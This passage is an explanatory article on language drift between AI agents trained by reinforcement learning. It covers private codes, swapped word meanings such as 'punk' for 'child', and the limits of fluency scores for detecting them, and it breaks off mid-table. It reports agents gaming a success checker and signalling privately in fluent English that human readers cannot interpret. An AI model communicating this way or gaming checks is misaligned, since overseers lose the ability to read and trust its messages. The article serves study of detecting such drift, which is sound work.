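# Fluent Messages Without Shared Meaning Between Artificial Agents

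## How artificial agents come to write English to one another

Some artificial agents first learn a human language from people, then keep learning from their success at a task with a partner. Language drift is a change in their messages during this second stage. Drifted messages can still read as good English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes an experiment in which one agent had to tell another which of two drawn scenes was the target. The first agent wrote "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both scenes. Its partner still picked the right scene, but a person reading the message could only guess.

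As the two agents learned together, the sentence came to carry extra information between them. Lazaridou and colleagues can only speculate about what it was. It may have been that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the pixels of the target picture were less intense. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) describes natural language as the main medium of exchange in systems built on large language models, so anyone who reads such messages has reason to ask whether the words mean what they seem to mean.

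### Imitation first, reward second

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call two-stage training the standard pipeline for goal-oriented dialogue agents.

The agent first learns to imitate people. It trains on human text, or on pictures with captions that people wrote, and learns to predict each word from the words before it (and from the picture, if there is one). The agent assigns each word of a human caption a probability p, and training makes the human wording more probable by lowering the sum of −log p over the caption. After this stage, the agent writes decent English but is often not much use. For example, Lu and colleagues mention dialogue agents that suggest generic locations when the job is to book a restaurant.

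Reinforcement learning is meant to fix that. The agent writes a message, a partner acts on it, and the outcome determines the reward, which in the game with the hats was 1 for the right picture and −1 for the wrong one. Training still uses a sum of −log p, but the words now come from the agent's own message instead of a human caption, and the sum is multiplied by the reward. This makes wording that led to success more probable and wording that led to failure less so.

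A person would make the best partner, but data from people are slow and expensive to collect, as Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) note in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, and the learning methods of the time needed far more data than anyone could supply. In self-play, an agent instead improves by interacting with copies of itself or with other agents in training, without people. Lowe and colleagues call the combination of imitation and self-play "supervised self-play".

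The agents get no reward for keeping the human meaning of the words. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, the speaker, the agent that writes, observes a situation *o* and sends a message *m*. The listener, the agent that acts, receives *m* and takes an action *a*. Both then get the reward R(*o*, *a*), which does not include the message. Swapping every message for a different one and retraining the listener to match would leave every reward unchanged. The agents therefore have "no incentive to preserve the initial language structure". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) later proved a related result about the reasoning text of a single model. Training on reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on how far the text can move from human language, whereas imitation does.

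The lack of an incentive to keep words' usual meanings does not by itself push agents away from them, and self-play can improve agents' language as well as damage it. When Lowe and colleagues alternated self-play with imitation in a game about images, the agents' command of the target language usually fell after a round of self-play and rose after the next round of imitation, with an upward trend overall. In a toy game with ten objects and ten words, they gave the agents examples for only four of the words. Through self-play, the agents found sensible uses for words without examples and ended with a language that solved the task and agreed with the examples. But for the other six words, the reward was the same whichever object each one named, as long as no two words named the same object.

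### A cup, a key and two languages

Most of the early experiments use a referential game, in which the speaker describes a target and the listener must pick it out from alternatives. For example, the objects might be a cup and a key, and the speaker might choose between "It is the cup" and "It is the key". Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, traces the game to a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis.

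Two pairs of agents are trained separately. One pair uses the sentences as English does. The other reverses them, so its speaker writes "It is the key" when the target is the cup, and its listener picks the cup. Each pair scores 100 percent, but when the speaker of one pair plays with the listener of the other, the score is zero. Testing an agent with partners it did not train with is called cross-play. The agents in the reversed pair have co-adapted, meaning that during training they adjusted to each other's habits and not to those of outsiders. A person who knows English would also score zero with the reversed speaker.

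There are n! ways to match n objects one-to-one with n messages, which is 2 for two objects and 3,628,800 for ten. If two pairs of agents each settled on a matching at random and then swapped partners, they would get 1/n of the objects right on average, no better than guessing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right, and so crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run.

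A perfect score does not rule out that two agents have swapped the meanings of two common nouns, but agents that start from English have little reason to do so, because they do not settle on conventions at random. After Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on an image game with 10,000 examples of human description, the agents did unevenly with one another but showed only a slight preference for their own partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found that language models that write their strategies as program code coordinate well with partners they have never met, even though their only feedback came from self-play.

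### Meaning as a convention

The reversed pair makes a mistake only by the standard of English. Lewis's signalling game illustrates this point, and Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain the game through the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere has to arrange the defence, but he can see only the lanterns that the sexton hangs in the belfry. Each man follows a rule, and the payoffs (the sexton's, then Revere's) depend only on whether the rules match.

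| | Revere reads one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere reads one lantern as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching combinations are equilibria: neither man can do better by changing his rule while the other keeps his. Any consistent pairing of signals with situations will serve, provided that both men use it. (If the sexton always hung one lantern and Revere ignored it, neither could gain by changing alone, so that is an equilibrium too, but Revere would be guessing.)

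Lewis extended the idea to whole languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he defines a language as a function that assigns to each sentence the conditions under which it is true. There are infinitely many such functions, and a population uses a particular one when its members, by convention, try to utter only sentences that are true according to it and trust others to do the same. English is one that millions of people happen to share. Two agents that have trained together are a population of two, and a different function works just as well for their purposes.

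Lewis's definition of a convention requires more than an equilibrium. The members of the population must also expect one another to conform, and this must be common knowledge among them. It would be rash to assume that small neural networks meet these conditions. Lepore and Stone discuss a similar case, the waggle dance honeybees use to report where nectar is. If the dance is hard-wired, it is not a convention in Lewis's sense, but the signalling game still describes it well. The argument about trained agents likewise depends only on the signalling game.

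A private convention can also build on a public one. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note, describes a forgetful man who writes "CER" for cereal in his shopping lists, a habit that builds on English but that nobody else shares. Agents that start from English can do the same, but their shorthand may be a complete, well-formed sentence, which a reader has no reason to take for shorthand.

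### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

In "Mike has a hat", three things that usually go together are separate. The literal meaning is the condition that makes the sentence true in English, which is that Mike has a hat. The speaker relies on the listener's habit of picking one scene rather than the other when it gets this sentence. What a person would understand is different again, because people take more from a sentence than its literal content. If one picture shows a dog and the other shows a dog and a cat, many people asked for "the picture with the dog" would choose the dog on its own.

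Philosophers usually describe the speaker's side in terms of intentions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of Paul Grice's theory, a speaker means something by intending the audience to form a belief through recognizing that intention. Reliance is a weaker notion that suits trained agents better, because we can apply it without settling whether they intend anything. An agent relies on its partner's habits if training rewarded the messages that those habits turned into right choices.

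Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. Semantic drift is the use of a word or sentence in a way that conflicts with its literal meaning. Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the partner interprets a message and how a person would, and it can occur even when the message is fluent and true. In an invented example, the target picture shows a girl with a red umbrella and the alternative shows the same girl with a red kite. The trained partner picks the umbrella picture every time.

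| Drift | Message | Literal truth | What a person would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | "girl umbrella umbrella red the" | Not a sentence, though the words fit the target | Probably pick the right picture |
| Semantic | "The girl is holding a red kite." | False of the target | Pick the wrong picture |
| Pragmatic | "The girl is holding something red." | True of both pictures | Guess |

The least fluent message does the least harm here and is the easiest to catch, since a program that checks only for fluency would flag it and pass the other two. Lazaridou and colleagues consider pragmatic drift the most severe kind, and probably the hardest to detect automatically, because detecting it requires knowing how a person would interpret the message in that task.

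Other researchers classify drift differently. Lu and colleagues keep structural and semantic drift but use "functional drift" for language that leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade. This label does not distinguish between cases where the words have changed meaning for the pair and cases where the agent has simply not done what it said. Sullivan and Koller treat all drift as one quantity, the statistical distance between human language and the model's output.

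### A test for shared meaning

A message has shared meaning if an outsider can act correctly on it using only their knowledge of English. The outsider sees the same pictures or options as the partner but has no history with the speaker.

The best outsider is a person, or human listener. A cheaper option is a fixed listener, an agent trained on human language and then frozen so that it cannot pick up the speaker's habits. A joint listener, by contrast, trains together with the speaker. Agents from separate training runs can also serve as outsiders, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) recommends such cross-play as a cheap proxy for play with people. Cross-play is weaker evidence about English in particular, since two runs with the same data and design might arrive at the same odd habit.

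If an agent's partner understands its messages better than an outsider does, that suggests the two agents share a private code. Lazaridou and colleagues use the difference between the partner's and the outsider's success rates as a proxy for pragmatic drift. The outsider's failure alone is not enough evidence, because the message may just be a poor description. "The girl is holding something red" would leave a person guessing even if it came from an agent that had never had a partner. A single round is also weak evidence, since a person guessing between two pictures will be right half the time.

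The test also checks only actions, which are a coarse guide to meaning. Lepore and Stone observe that one lantern in the belfry could mean that the British are coming by land or be an instruction to prepare the land defences, and that Lewis's game does not distinguish the two. This does not affect the test, because a newcomer who knew the code would defend the land side on either reading.

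## What fluency scores measure and what they leave out

Researchers often report automatically computed scores instead of testing messages on people. Three are common in work on language drift: the perplexity of human sentences under the trained agent, the log-probability of the agent's messages under a frozen language model, and the KL penalty, a training loss term that grows as the agent moves away from a reference model. Researchers use all three as evidence that agents still write readable English. But the scores measure different things, and some can stay unchanged when two agents swap the meanings of their words.

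### Perplexity on human sentences

For this measure, researchers set aside sentences that people wrote and check how well the trained agent predicts them. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln π(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, *o*) ),

where π is the probability that the agent gives to token wᵢ after the earlier tokens, in situation *o*. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a plain reading: a perplexity of *k* means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely tokens.

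Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, used this measure while developing agents that negotiate. (This is Mike Lewis, not the philosopher.) It is also close to the distance by which Sullivan and Koller define drift, the average KL divergence from human language P to the model π, which splits into two parts:

KL(P‖π) = −Σ P(*m*) ln π(*m*) − H(P).

The first part is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to human text, which is the logarithm of perplexity before dividing by length. The second part, H(P), is the entropy of human language, which does not depend on the model.

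Perplexity is calculated on human sentences, so it can miss large changes in the agent's own messages. Suppose an agent starts writing nonsense in half its messages and still writes normal English in the other half. It now gives every human sentence half the probability it used to, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sentence's negative log-probability. Over ten tokens, that is 0.069 per token, which raises perplexity by only 7 percent. The negotiating agent of Lewis and colleagues showed the same percentage rise after reinforcement learning, from 5.47 to 5.86, and people could still converse with it. Perplexity alone would not distinguish that agent from the one that writes nonsense half the time.

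One partial fix is to score the model's own text as well. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports "human" and "generated" perplexity side by side for models that imitate users. A model with low perplexity on its own text and high perplexity on human text is self-consistent but matches people poorly. A pair of agents with a private code would probably show the same pattern.

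Averaging over tokens can also hide serious errors, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a long sentence. If an agent has come to call red things blue, it might describe a red ball by giving the human word "red" a probability of 0.01 and predicting every other word with certainty. Its perplexity would be 4.6 on a three-word description but only 1.5 on a twelve-word one. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this for copying a string of bits. For a broad class of language models, a model that copies ever longer stretches of one string with certainty must get some other long strings wrong, even as its perplexity on those strings approaches 1, the value for perfect prediction.

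### The probability of the agent's own messages

The most direct fluency score takes a language model trained on English, freezes it, and computes the log-probability of what the agent wrote:

log p(*m*) = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

Lazaridou and colleagues use log p(*m*) to measure structural drift, and it measures this well. Messages from their ordinary captioning model averaged −8.63. After they tuned the model on reward alone, the average fell to −442, and one message began "it is camping camping". *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) adds log p(*m*) to the reward, so that the agent gets a higher reward for sending probable English.

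Probable English is not quite the same as good English. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a handful of machine-written continuations. The two with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one in very simple language, while the highest went to a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place. Paying agents for probable text can have a similar effect: the agent of Lee and colleagues overused common tokens, quotation marks above all. An agent that sent the same common sentence in every situation would get an excellent log p(*m*) and communicate nothing. (Its perplexity on human sentences would be terrible, which is a good reason to look at both.)

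### The KL penalty

A KL penalty compares the agent with a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. In situation *o* it is

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(*m* | *o*) ln [ π(*m* | *o*) / p(*m* | *o*) ],

and training subtracts β times this amount from the reward, with β setting how much drift costs. In practice, a program estimates the sum from sampled messages by averaging log π − log p over their tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for materials science, gives the usual reason for the penalty: without it, reinforcement learning can lead to "language degradation, format drift" and outputs that exploit the reward.

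The order of the two distributions matters. Sullivan and Koller's KL(P‖π) is large when the agent gives low probability to things people write, while the penalty KL(π‖p) is large when the agent writes things that the reference model gives low probability. An agent that uses only a small part of English can therefore do badly on KL(P‖π) and fairly well on KL(π‖p).

It matters even more whether the reference model takes the situation as input. Some do, as in the formula above. Others are plain language models, so the formula has p(*m*) in place of p(*m* | *o*).

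| Quantity | Whose text | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human sentences | People's | The agent stops predicting what people write |
| log p(*m*) | The agent's | Garbled or unusual wording |
| KL penalty, reference model without the situation | The agent's | Unusual wording, and messages that vary with the situation |
| KL penalty, reference model with the situation | The agent's | Wording that is unusual for that situation |

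### Four balls and four sentences

Suppose a speaker has a different sentence, m(*o*), for each of *n* equally likely situations *o*, and its partner always acts correctly.

1. The average fluency score is (1/*n*) Σ log p(m(*o*)), which depends only on which sentences the speaker uses and how often.
2. Now reassign the sentences among the situations. The speaker still uses the same *n* sentences equally often, so the sum has the same terms in a different order.
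3. Once the partner has learned the new assignment, the task reward is the same too, as with the cup and the key.
4. Every sentence that moved now goes with a situation it does not describe.

Task reward plus any function of the message alone therefore has the same value for English and for the reassigned code. This can be shown with an example of four balls, in which each ball is given the name of the next one in the list and the log-probabilities are made up.

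| Target | English | log p(*m*) | After the rotation | log p(*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | "the red ball" | −6.0 | "the blue ball" | −6.2 |
| Blue ball | "the blue ball" | −6.2 | "the green ball" | −6.4 |
| Green ball | "the green ball" | −6.4 | "the yellow ball" | −6.6 |
| Yellow ball | "the yellow ball" | −6.6 | "the red ball" | −6.0 |
| Average | | −6.3 | | −6.3 |

Rotating which sentence goes with which ball leaves the fluency score unchanged, even though the trained partner still picks the right ball 100 percent of the time and a person never does. All 24 ways of matching the sentences with the balls have an average score of −6.3, but only one agrees with what the sentences mean in English. A KL penalty is also the same for all 24 if its reference model isn't given the situation, because rematching only changes which message distribution goes with which ball.

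The argument assumes that all situations are equally likely. When some are more common than others, swapping names can change the fluency score, but the change does not always favour the truthful naming. Suppose that the language model assigns "the red ball" four times the probability of "the green ball", but in this game the green ball is the target in 70 percent of rounds and the red ball in 10 percent. Swapping the two names then raises the average log p(*m*) by (0.7 − 0.1) × ln 4, or about 0.83, so a reward for fluency would encourage the agents to misname the balls. If the language model had learned from descriptions of the same game, it would assign "the green ball" the higher probability, and the truthful naming would score better than the swap.

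Agents that start from English are unlikely to rotate their words like this, but the fluency score would not detect it if they did. Experiments have found milder mismatches between fluency and meaning. For example, when Lee and colleagues rewarded an agent only for producing probable English, it scored slightly better on fluency than an agent rewarded for both probable English and matching a picture, but it drifted further from the intended meaning.

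### A penalty that made messages more like English

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, recognised early on that a KL penalty could make messages resemble English without preserving their meaning. Their two agents started with no language. The sender described a photograph using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the receiver had to pick out that photograph from 128. To pull the messages towards English, they trained a language model on human captions and penalised the sender by KL(π(*m* | *o*)‖p(*m*)). The language model never took a photograph as input, so the penalty did not measure whether a message matched its photograph.

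A receiver that learned from human captions served as the comparison. The omission score in the table is how much the probability the receiver assigns to the right photograph drops when the most important word is deleted. Human sentences tend to score high because they concentrate information in a few content words.

| Messages | Success | Omission score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own, no penalty | 95.65% | 0.193 |
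| Agents' own, with the KL penalty | 52.51% | 0.258 |
| Human captions | 52.51% | 0.287 |

With the penalty, the agents' messages were closer to English on the omission score and had the same success rate as human captions. But the receiver had learned alongside the sender, so its success doesn't show what a person would understand, or that the agents had learned something equivalent to English. Havrylov and Titov call the penalty "a weak form of grounding" and point out that "red" in the agents' language might refer to blue. They argued this from the form of the penalty and did not measure how often such mismatches occurred.

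The fall from 95.65 to 52.51 percent may also have less to do with English than it seems. Averaged over photographs, this kind of penalty splits into two parts:

average KL(π(*m* | *o*)‖p(*m*)) = I(*m*; *o*) + KL(π̄(*m*)‖p(*m*)).

The first part, I(*m*; *o*), is the mutual information between message and photograph, or how much a receiver that knows the code can learn about the photograph from the message. The second part measures how far the agent's overall mix of messages, π̄, is from English. The penalty therefore increases as messages become more informative, even if that mix matches the language model perfectly. To identify one photograph in 128 every time, a message must carry at least log₂ 128 = 7 bits, which adds about 4.9 to the penalty in natural-log units.

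Havrylov and Titov proposed the more direct remedy of training the sender to caption photographs as well as play the game. They used a quarter of the training data for captioning and the rest for the game. The sender's captions were about as close to human ones as those of a sender trained only on captioning, and both scored 0.195 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words. Fluent messages unrelated to the photograph are less likely to score well on BLEU-4 than on log p(*m*), because BLEU-4 compares each caption with what people wrote about the same photograph.

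### Scoring a message together with its object

The same idea works for measurement, with a frozen captioner in place of the plain language model. The captioner gives the probability p(*m* | *o*) of a sentence *m* for a particular object *o*. In the game with four balls, suppose that it gives the right sentence a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Before the rotation, the mean log-probability is ln 0.97, or about −0.03. After the rotation, every message has a probability of 0.01 for its object, so the mean falls to ln 0.01, or about −4.61.

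Lazaridou and colleagues use log p(*m* | *i*), where *i* is the target image, to measure semantic drift. One of their speakers wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" for the ground. The sentence is fluent, and a reader can find the error only by looking at the picture.

A KL penalty with the captioner as its reference model changes in the same way. For a speaker that always sends the same sentence for a given ball, the penalty rises from 0.03 to 4.61. Because the task reward is the same before and after the rotation, any positive β makes English the better option. Perplexity on human sentences also gets worse, provided the agent receives each sentence with its situation. When shown the red ball, the rotated agent gives a high probability to "the blue ball" and a low one to the human description.

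Conditional scores need more data, which helps explain why researchers do not always use them. Plain English text is easy to find, but training a captioner requires pictures with descriptions. A negotiation may have no obvious equivalent of a captioner, because people in the same position could reasonably say very different things.

### Choosing among true sentences

A conditional score is still incomplete, because a speaker can usually say more than one true thing. In the dataset that Lazaridou and colleagues used, people described one cartoon scene in five ways, writing among other things that Jenny was scared of the bear, that Mike was scared of the bear, and that the two of them were sitting by a fire. A speaker limited to these captions can only describe the scene truthfully, but it still chooses which caption to use.

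If *k* sentences are all true and fluent, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ *k* bits beyond what the sentences mean. A choice among five captions can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. A game with two images requires only one bit, so two true sentences are enough for a private code.

Suppose both pictures show Mike in a hat and Jenny sitting down. The speaker sends "Mike has a hat" when the target is the brighter picture and "Jenny is sitting" when it is the darker one. The trained partner picks the target every time, while a person picks it half the time. If the captioner gives each of five true captions a probability of 0.2, the conditional score is ln 0.2 = −1.61 whichever caption the speaker sends. The fluency score does not reveal the code either, since both sentences are ordinary English. Lazaridou and colleagues found a similar but much smaller gap in accuracy between trained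 partners and people when their speaker could send only human-written captions.

A helpful speaker also chooses among true sentences. If only the target shows a bear, mentioning the bear is a good choice that anyone can follow. The captioner's score does not depend on the other picture, so it is the same for a helpful choice and for one that only the agents understand.

The KL penalty does at least apply to the agent's choice of caption. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over five captions and the agent always sends the same one for a given pair of pictures, the penalty is ln 5, or 1.61. More generally, by the same reasoning as for the photographs, the average penalty cannot be smaller than the information that the choice carries about the other picture. Conveying one bit requires an average penalty of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so keeping the average below that rules out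 a perfect private code in the two-image game. But mentioning the bear incurs just as large a penalty as a private signal does, so a limit strict enough to prevent the code would also make it hard for the speaker to be helpful.

### When a bad score is informative

Perplexity is still useful because a very bad score is good evidence that people cannot read the text. Some of the best examples come from Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. They trained agents on dialogues about tasks such as finding a train. Word-by-word reinforcement learning raised one agent's success rate from 61 to 79 percent, but its perplexity on human responses rose from 3.98 to 17.11, and its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The agent had learned to string together train numbers, places and days, which satisfied the program that checked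 for success but would have been of little use to a passenger.

Zhao and colleagues trained an agent that chose among internal actions it had learned from human dialogue. During reinforcement learning, they did not change the part that turns actions into words. This agent also reached a 79 percent success rate, but its perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22. Success rates alone would have made the two agents look equally good. Zhao and colleagues suggest plotting the best reward an agent achieves within each limit on perplexity, so that anyone who reports a high reward also shows how much the agent's language worsened.

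Smaller rises in perplexity are harder to interpret. Lewis and colleagues reasonably note that their agents' divergence from human language might reflect "different strategic decisions about what to say". An agent's perplexity on human sentences depends on how well it predicts both what people would say in a given situation and how they would phrase it. If an agent holds out for a better offer where most people would give in, its perplexity rises even if its English is flawless. In Zhao and colleagues' work, one bargaining agent's perplexity rose from 5.35 to 6.14 while the number of different responses it used more than tripled. They found that it had learned several new strategies.

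Conversely, every step can look normal even though the behaviour as a whole has changed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scores a trained agent's actions under the model it started from. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, each action remained plausible under the original model. To compare whole sequences, the paper sums log π − log p over all steps, so that small preferences in the same direction accumulate.

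A bad fluency score is more informative than a good one. A score like −442 almost certainly means something has gone wrong, but a normal score can come from English, from a rotated code, or from agents signaling privately through which true sentences they choose.

### Surface statistics in recent work on agent dialogue

Agents built on large language models rarely produce anything as broken as "camping camping", and some recent work measures the variety of their language instead. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, propose a score for conversations between such agents that multiplies three numbers:

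CORE = [H(C) / log K] × (1 − *r*)^α × (1 − *s*)^β.

H(C) is the entropy of the conversation's spread over clusters of similar content, and K is the maximum number of clusters. The term *r* is the share of repeated word sequences, and *s* is the average similarity between consecutive utterances. The exponents α and β describe how unevenly the agents use words and how fast their vocabulary grows. All these terms come from the text, and none depends on the task or on whether anyone understood the messages.

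Pandey and colleagues computed the score for 5,760 conversations among eight models. The score is good at catching loops. A conversation in which two agents kept repeating that they had a great deal for each other scored 0.004.

A conversation can score high on CORE even when the agents are discussing something that does not exist. In the cooperative condition, the prompt told the agents to work together on a puzzle but did not include one. Two agents talked as if they had one, dividing up a grid, reporting a sequence of numbers in its top row and starting to decode a hidden message. Their conversation scored 0.407, well above the cooperative average of 0.163. Pandey and colleagues present CORE mainly as a measure of linguistic diversity, and the score is reasonable on that reading. But they also say it captures how effectively agents use language, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

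The penalty for repetition can also work against clear communication. Two agents that always say "the red ball" for the red ball will repeat themselves a lot, but a person would easily understand them.

Other recent work combines surface statistics with other kinds of evaluation. *Interaction Theater* (2026) measures agents' comments with word entropy and text compression, then checks the findings with measures of semantic similarity and a language model as judge. *MirrorBench* (2026) compares the vocabulary of simulated users with that of real ones and adds judges that rate realism. *StoryMI* (2026), which generates therapy conversations, reports perplexity and word diversity but finds that such measures do not explain differences in therapeutic quality. These additions help, but a judge that reads only the text can't detect a rotation any better than log p(*m*) can, because it has no information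 about which ball was the target.

In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) instead measure the relation between messages. Even when the message before the current one is known, some uncertainty remains about the next message. Their score is the share of that uncertainty that the current message removes. The score fell by 87 to 92 percent when they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, so it depends on more than fluency. They caution that the score does not establish that a message is correct.

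Scores of this kind rest on mutual information, which measures how well one thing predicts another, regardless of what either is called. A consistent rotation of the messages therefore preserves the relation, although swapping them at random would destroy it. In the four-ball example, the speaker's sentence identifies exactly which ball its partner should pick, so it carries 2 bits both in English and after the rotation.

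## Translation through English: when "punk" means "child"

Lee and colleagues found trained agents that had given an English word a new meaning, much as in the invented example of the rotated ball names. In their game, one agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. After training, the first agent in one pair often wrote "punk" where the human translation had "child", and its partner translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German word for child.

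### A game with a known right answer

Both agents were neural translation models first trained on human translations of talks, the speaker from French to English and the listener from English to German. The game used Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 photographs with a caption in each of the three languages.

1. The speaker reads a French caption and writes an English message *m*.
2. The listener reads *m* and gives a probability to the human German caption *g*.
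3. The speaker's reward is log p_B(*g* | *m*), where p_B is the listener's probability.
4. The listener trains on the same round, which makes the German caption more probable given that message.

Lee and colleagues used the human English captions only for measurement, not for training. Unlike a negotiator, the speaker has one right thing to say, which is what the French caption says, and every French caption has a human English caption with the same content. If the speaker's messages match the English captions less well after the game than before it, the speaker has drifted.

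The speaker had no incentive to end a message and tended to repeat the same token over and over, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Without the cap, a worse match might have been due only to the repeated tokens.

### Counting matching words

They measured the match with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe its central idea as closeness to a professional human translation. BLEU starts from four precisions. The first, p₁, is the share of words in the machine's text that also occur in the human text, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human version, so repetition does not help. Then

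BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the machine's text is shorter than the human's, in which case it is lower. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The table shows how three messages score against the human caption "a child sitting on a rock formation". The first message comes from the pair of agents that used "punk", and the other two are invented.

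| Message | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" | 4/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| "a punk sitting on a rock formation" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| "a kid sitting on a rock formation" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |

A sentence with no matches at one run length scores zero, which is one reason to add up the matches over a whole test set before multiplying. In the other two rows, "punk" and "kid" lower the score by the same amount, although only "punk" changes the meaning. BLEU also responds to both vocabulary and grammar. Papineni and colleagues found that single-word matches best predict how people rate a translation's accuracy, while longer runs better predict its fluency. The game therefore measures exactly how far the English has moved from the human version, but one BLEU score cannot separate changed meanings from broken grammar.

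### What reward alone did to the English

When Lee and colleagues trained the agents on the reward alone, German BLEU rose from 16.30 to 24.51, and English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In a separate run, they froze the speaker and let only the listener learn. German BLEU still rose to 22.37, so most of the gain did not require changing the English. Letting the speaker learn too added about 2 points of German BLEU and lowered English BLEU by nearly 15.

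One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" five more times. The message lacks the word "man", but the listener's German sentence describes an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

"Punk" is the clearest case because Lee and colleagues counted it. The speaker used "punk" for 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose English version contains "child". No training data linked the two words, so the agents must have acquired the new meaning during the game. For the message about the child on the rock formation, the listener's German matched the human caption word for word. But for a toddler eating a snack at a table, the speaker wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", and the listener's German described a child at a table reading a book.

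Lee and colleagues do not trace how the swap began, but under the training rules it could have begun simply. Suppose the speaker, which sometimes produces unlikely words, writes "punk" for the French *enfant*. The human German caption contains *Kind*, so the listener learns to produce *Kind* after "punk". The speaker then receives a higher reward the next time it writes "punk" for *enfant*, so it uses the word more often.

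The count is weaker evidence of fluent messages with altered meanings than it first appears, because it comes from one speaker that was trained without any reward for fluency and wrote ungrammatical text. Anyone reading "sitting sitting on on" would know that something was wrong, even without noticing "punk". Lee and colleagues saw similar swaps, to a lesser extent, in speakers that were rewarded for fluency, but they give no count. They saw none in speakers that were also rewarded for matching a picture.

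### Rewards for fluency and for matching a picture

The full reward with both additions is

R = log p_B(*g* | *m*) + β_LM log p_LM(*m*) + β_G log p_G(*i* | *m*).

The first term is the original reward for the German. The second is the fluency reward described earlier, with p_LM taken from a language model trained on English text. In the third, *i* is the photograph that the caption describes, which neither agent sees, and p_G comes from a separate model trained to match photographs with captions. This term is higher when the message better identifies the right photograph. The two β values weight the second and third terms.

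As in the game with four balls, log p_LM(*m*) does not depend on what the message should describe, but the picture term does. A listener may learn that "punk" means a child, but the picture model does not train with the agents. If it has learned to connect "punk" with mohawks, the speaker will keep losing reward for using the word that way.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
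| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model (WikiText103) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, language model (WikiText103) and picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Reward and language model (MS COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Reward, language model (MS COCO captions) and picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With a language model trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding the picture term raised it to 23.65. The picture term did little by itself, because the right nouns can be enough to identify a photograph even when they don't form a sentence.

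The agents with only the language-model term scored slightly better on fluency than those with both terms, even though their English was further from the human translations. Choosing between the two pairs by fluency would therefore have favored the one with less accurate English. That pair scored better partly because Lee and colleagues measured fluency with a language model trained on WikiText103, the same text behind one of the fluency rewards. A speaker rewarded only for German and probable English can be optimized more fully for that score than one that must also match a photograph.

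The caption about the old man shows how a speaker can gain fluency by leaving out content. The speaker with only the language-model term wrote that he was "in a jacket", and neither its message nor the German translation gave the jacket's colour. With the picture term, the speaker wrote "in a black jacket", and the German included the colour. Every extra word adds a negative number to log p_LM(*m*), so dropping "black" makes the sentence more probable.

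Lee and colleagues found signs of the same thing across many sentences. Using a test set from the talks, they checked how often the speaker used a word of a given type when the human translation contained it.

| Words in the human translation | Reward alone | With language model | With language model and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
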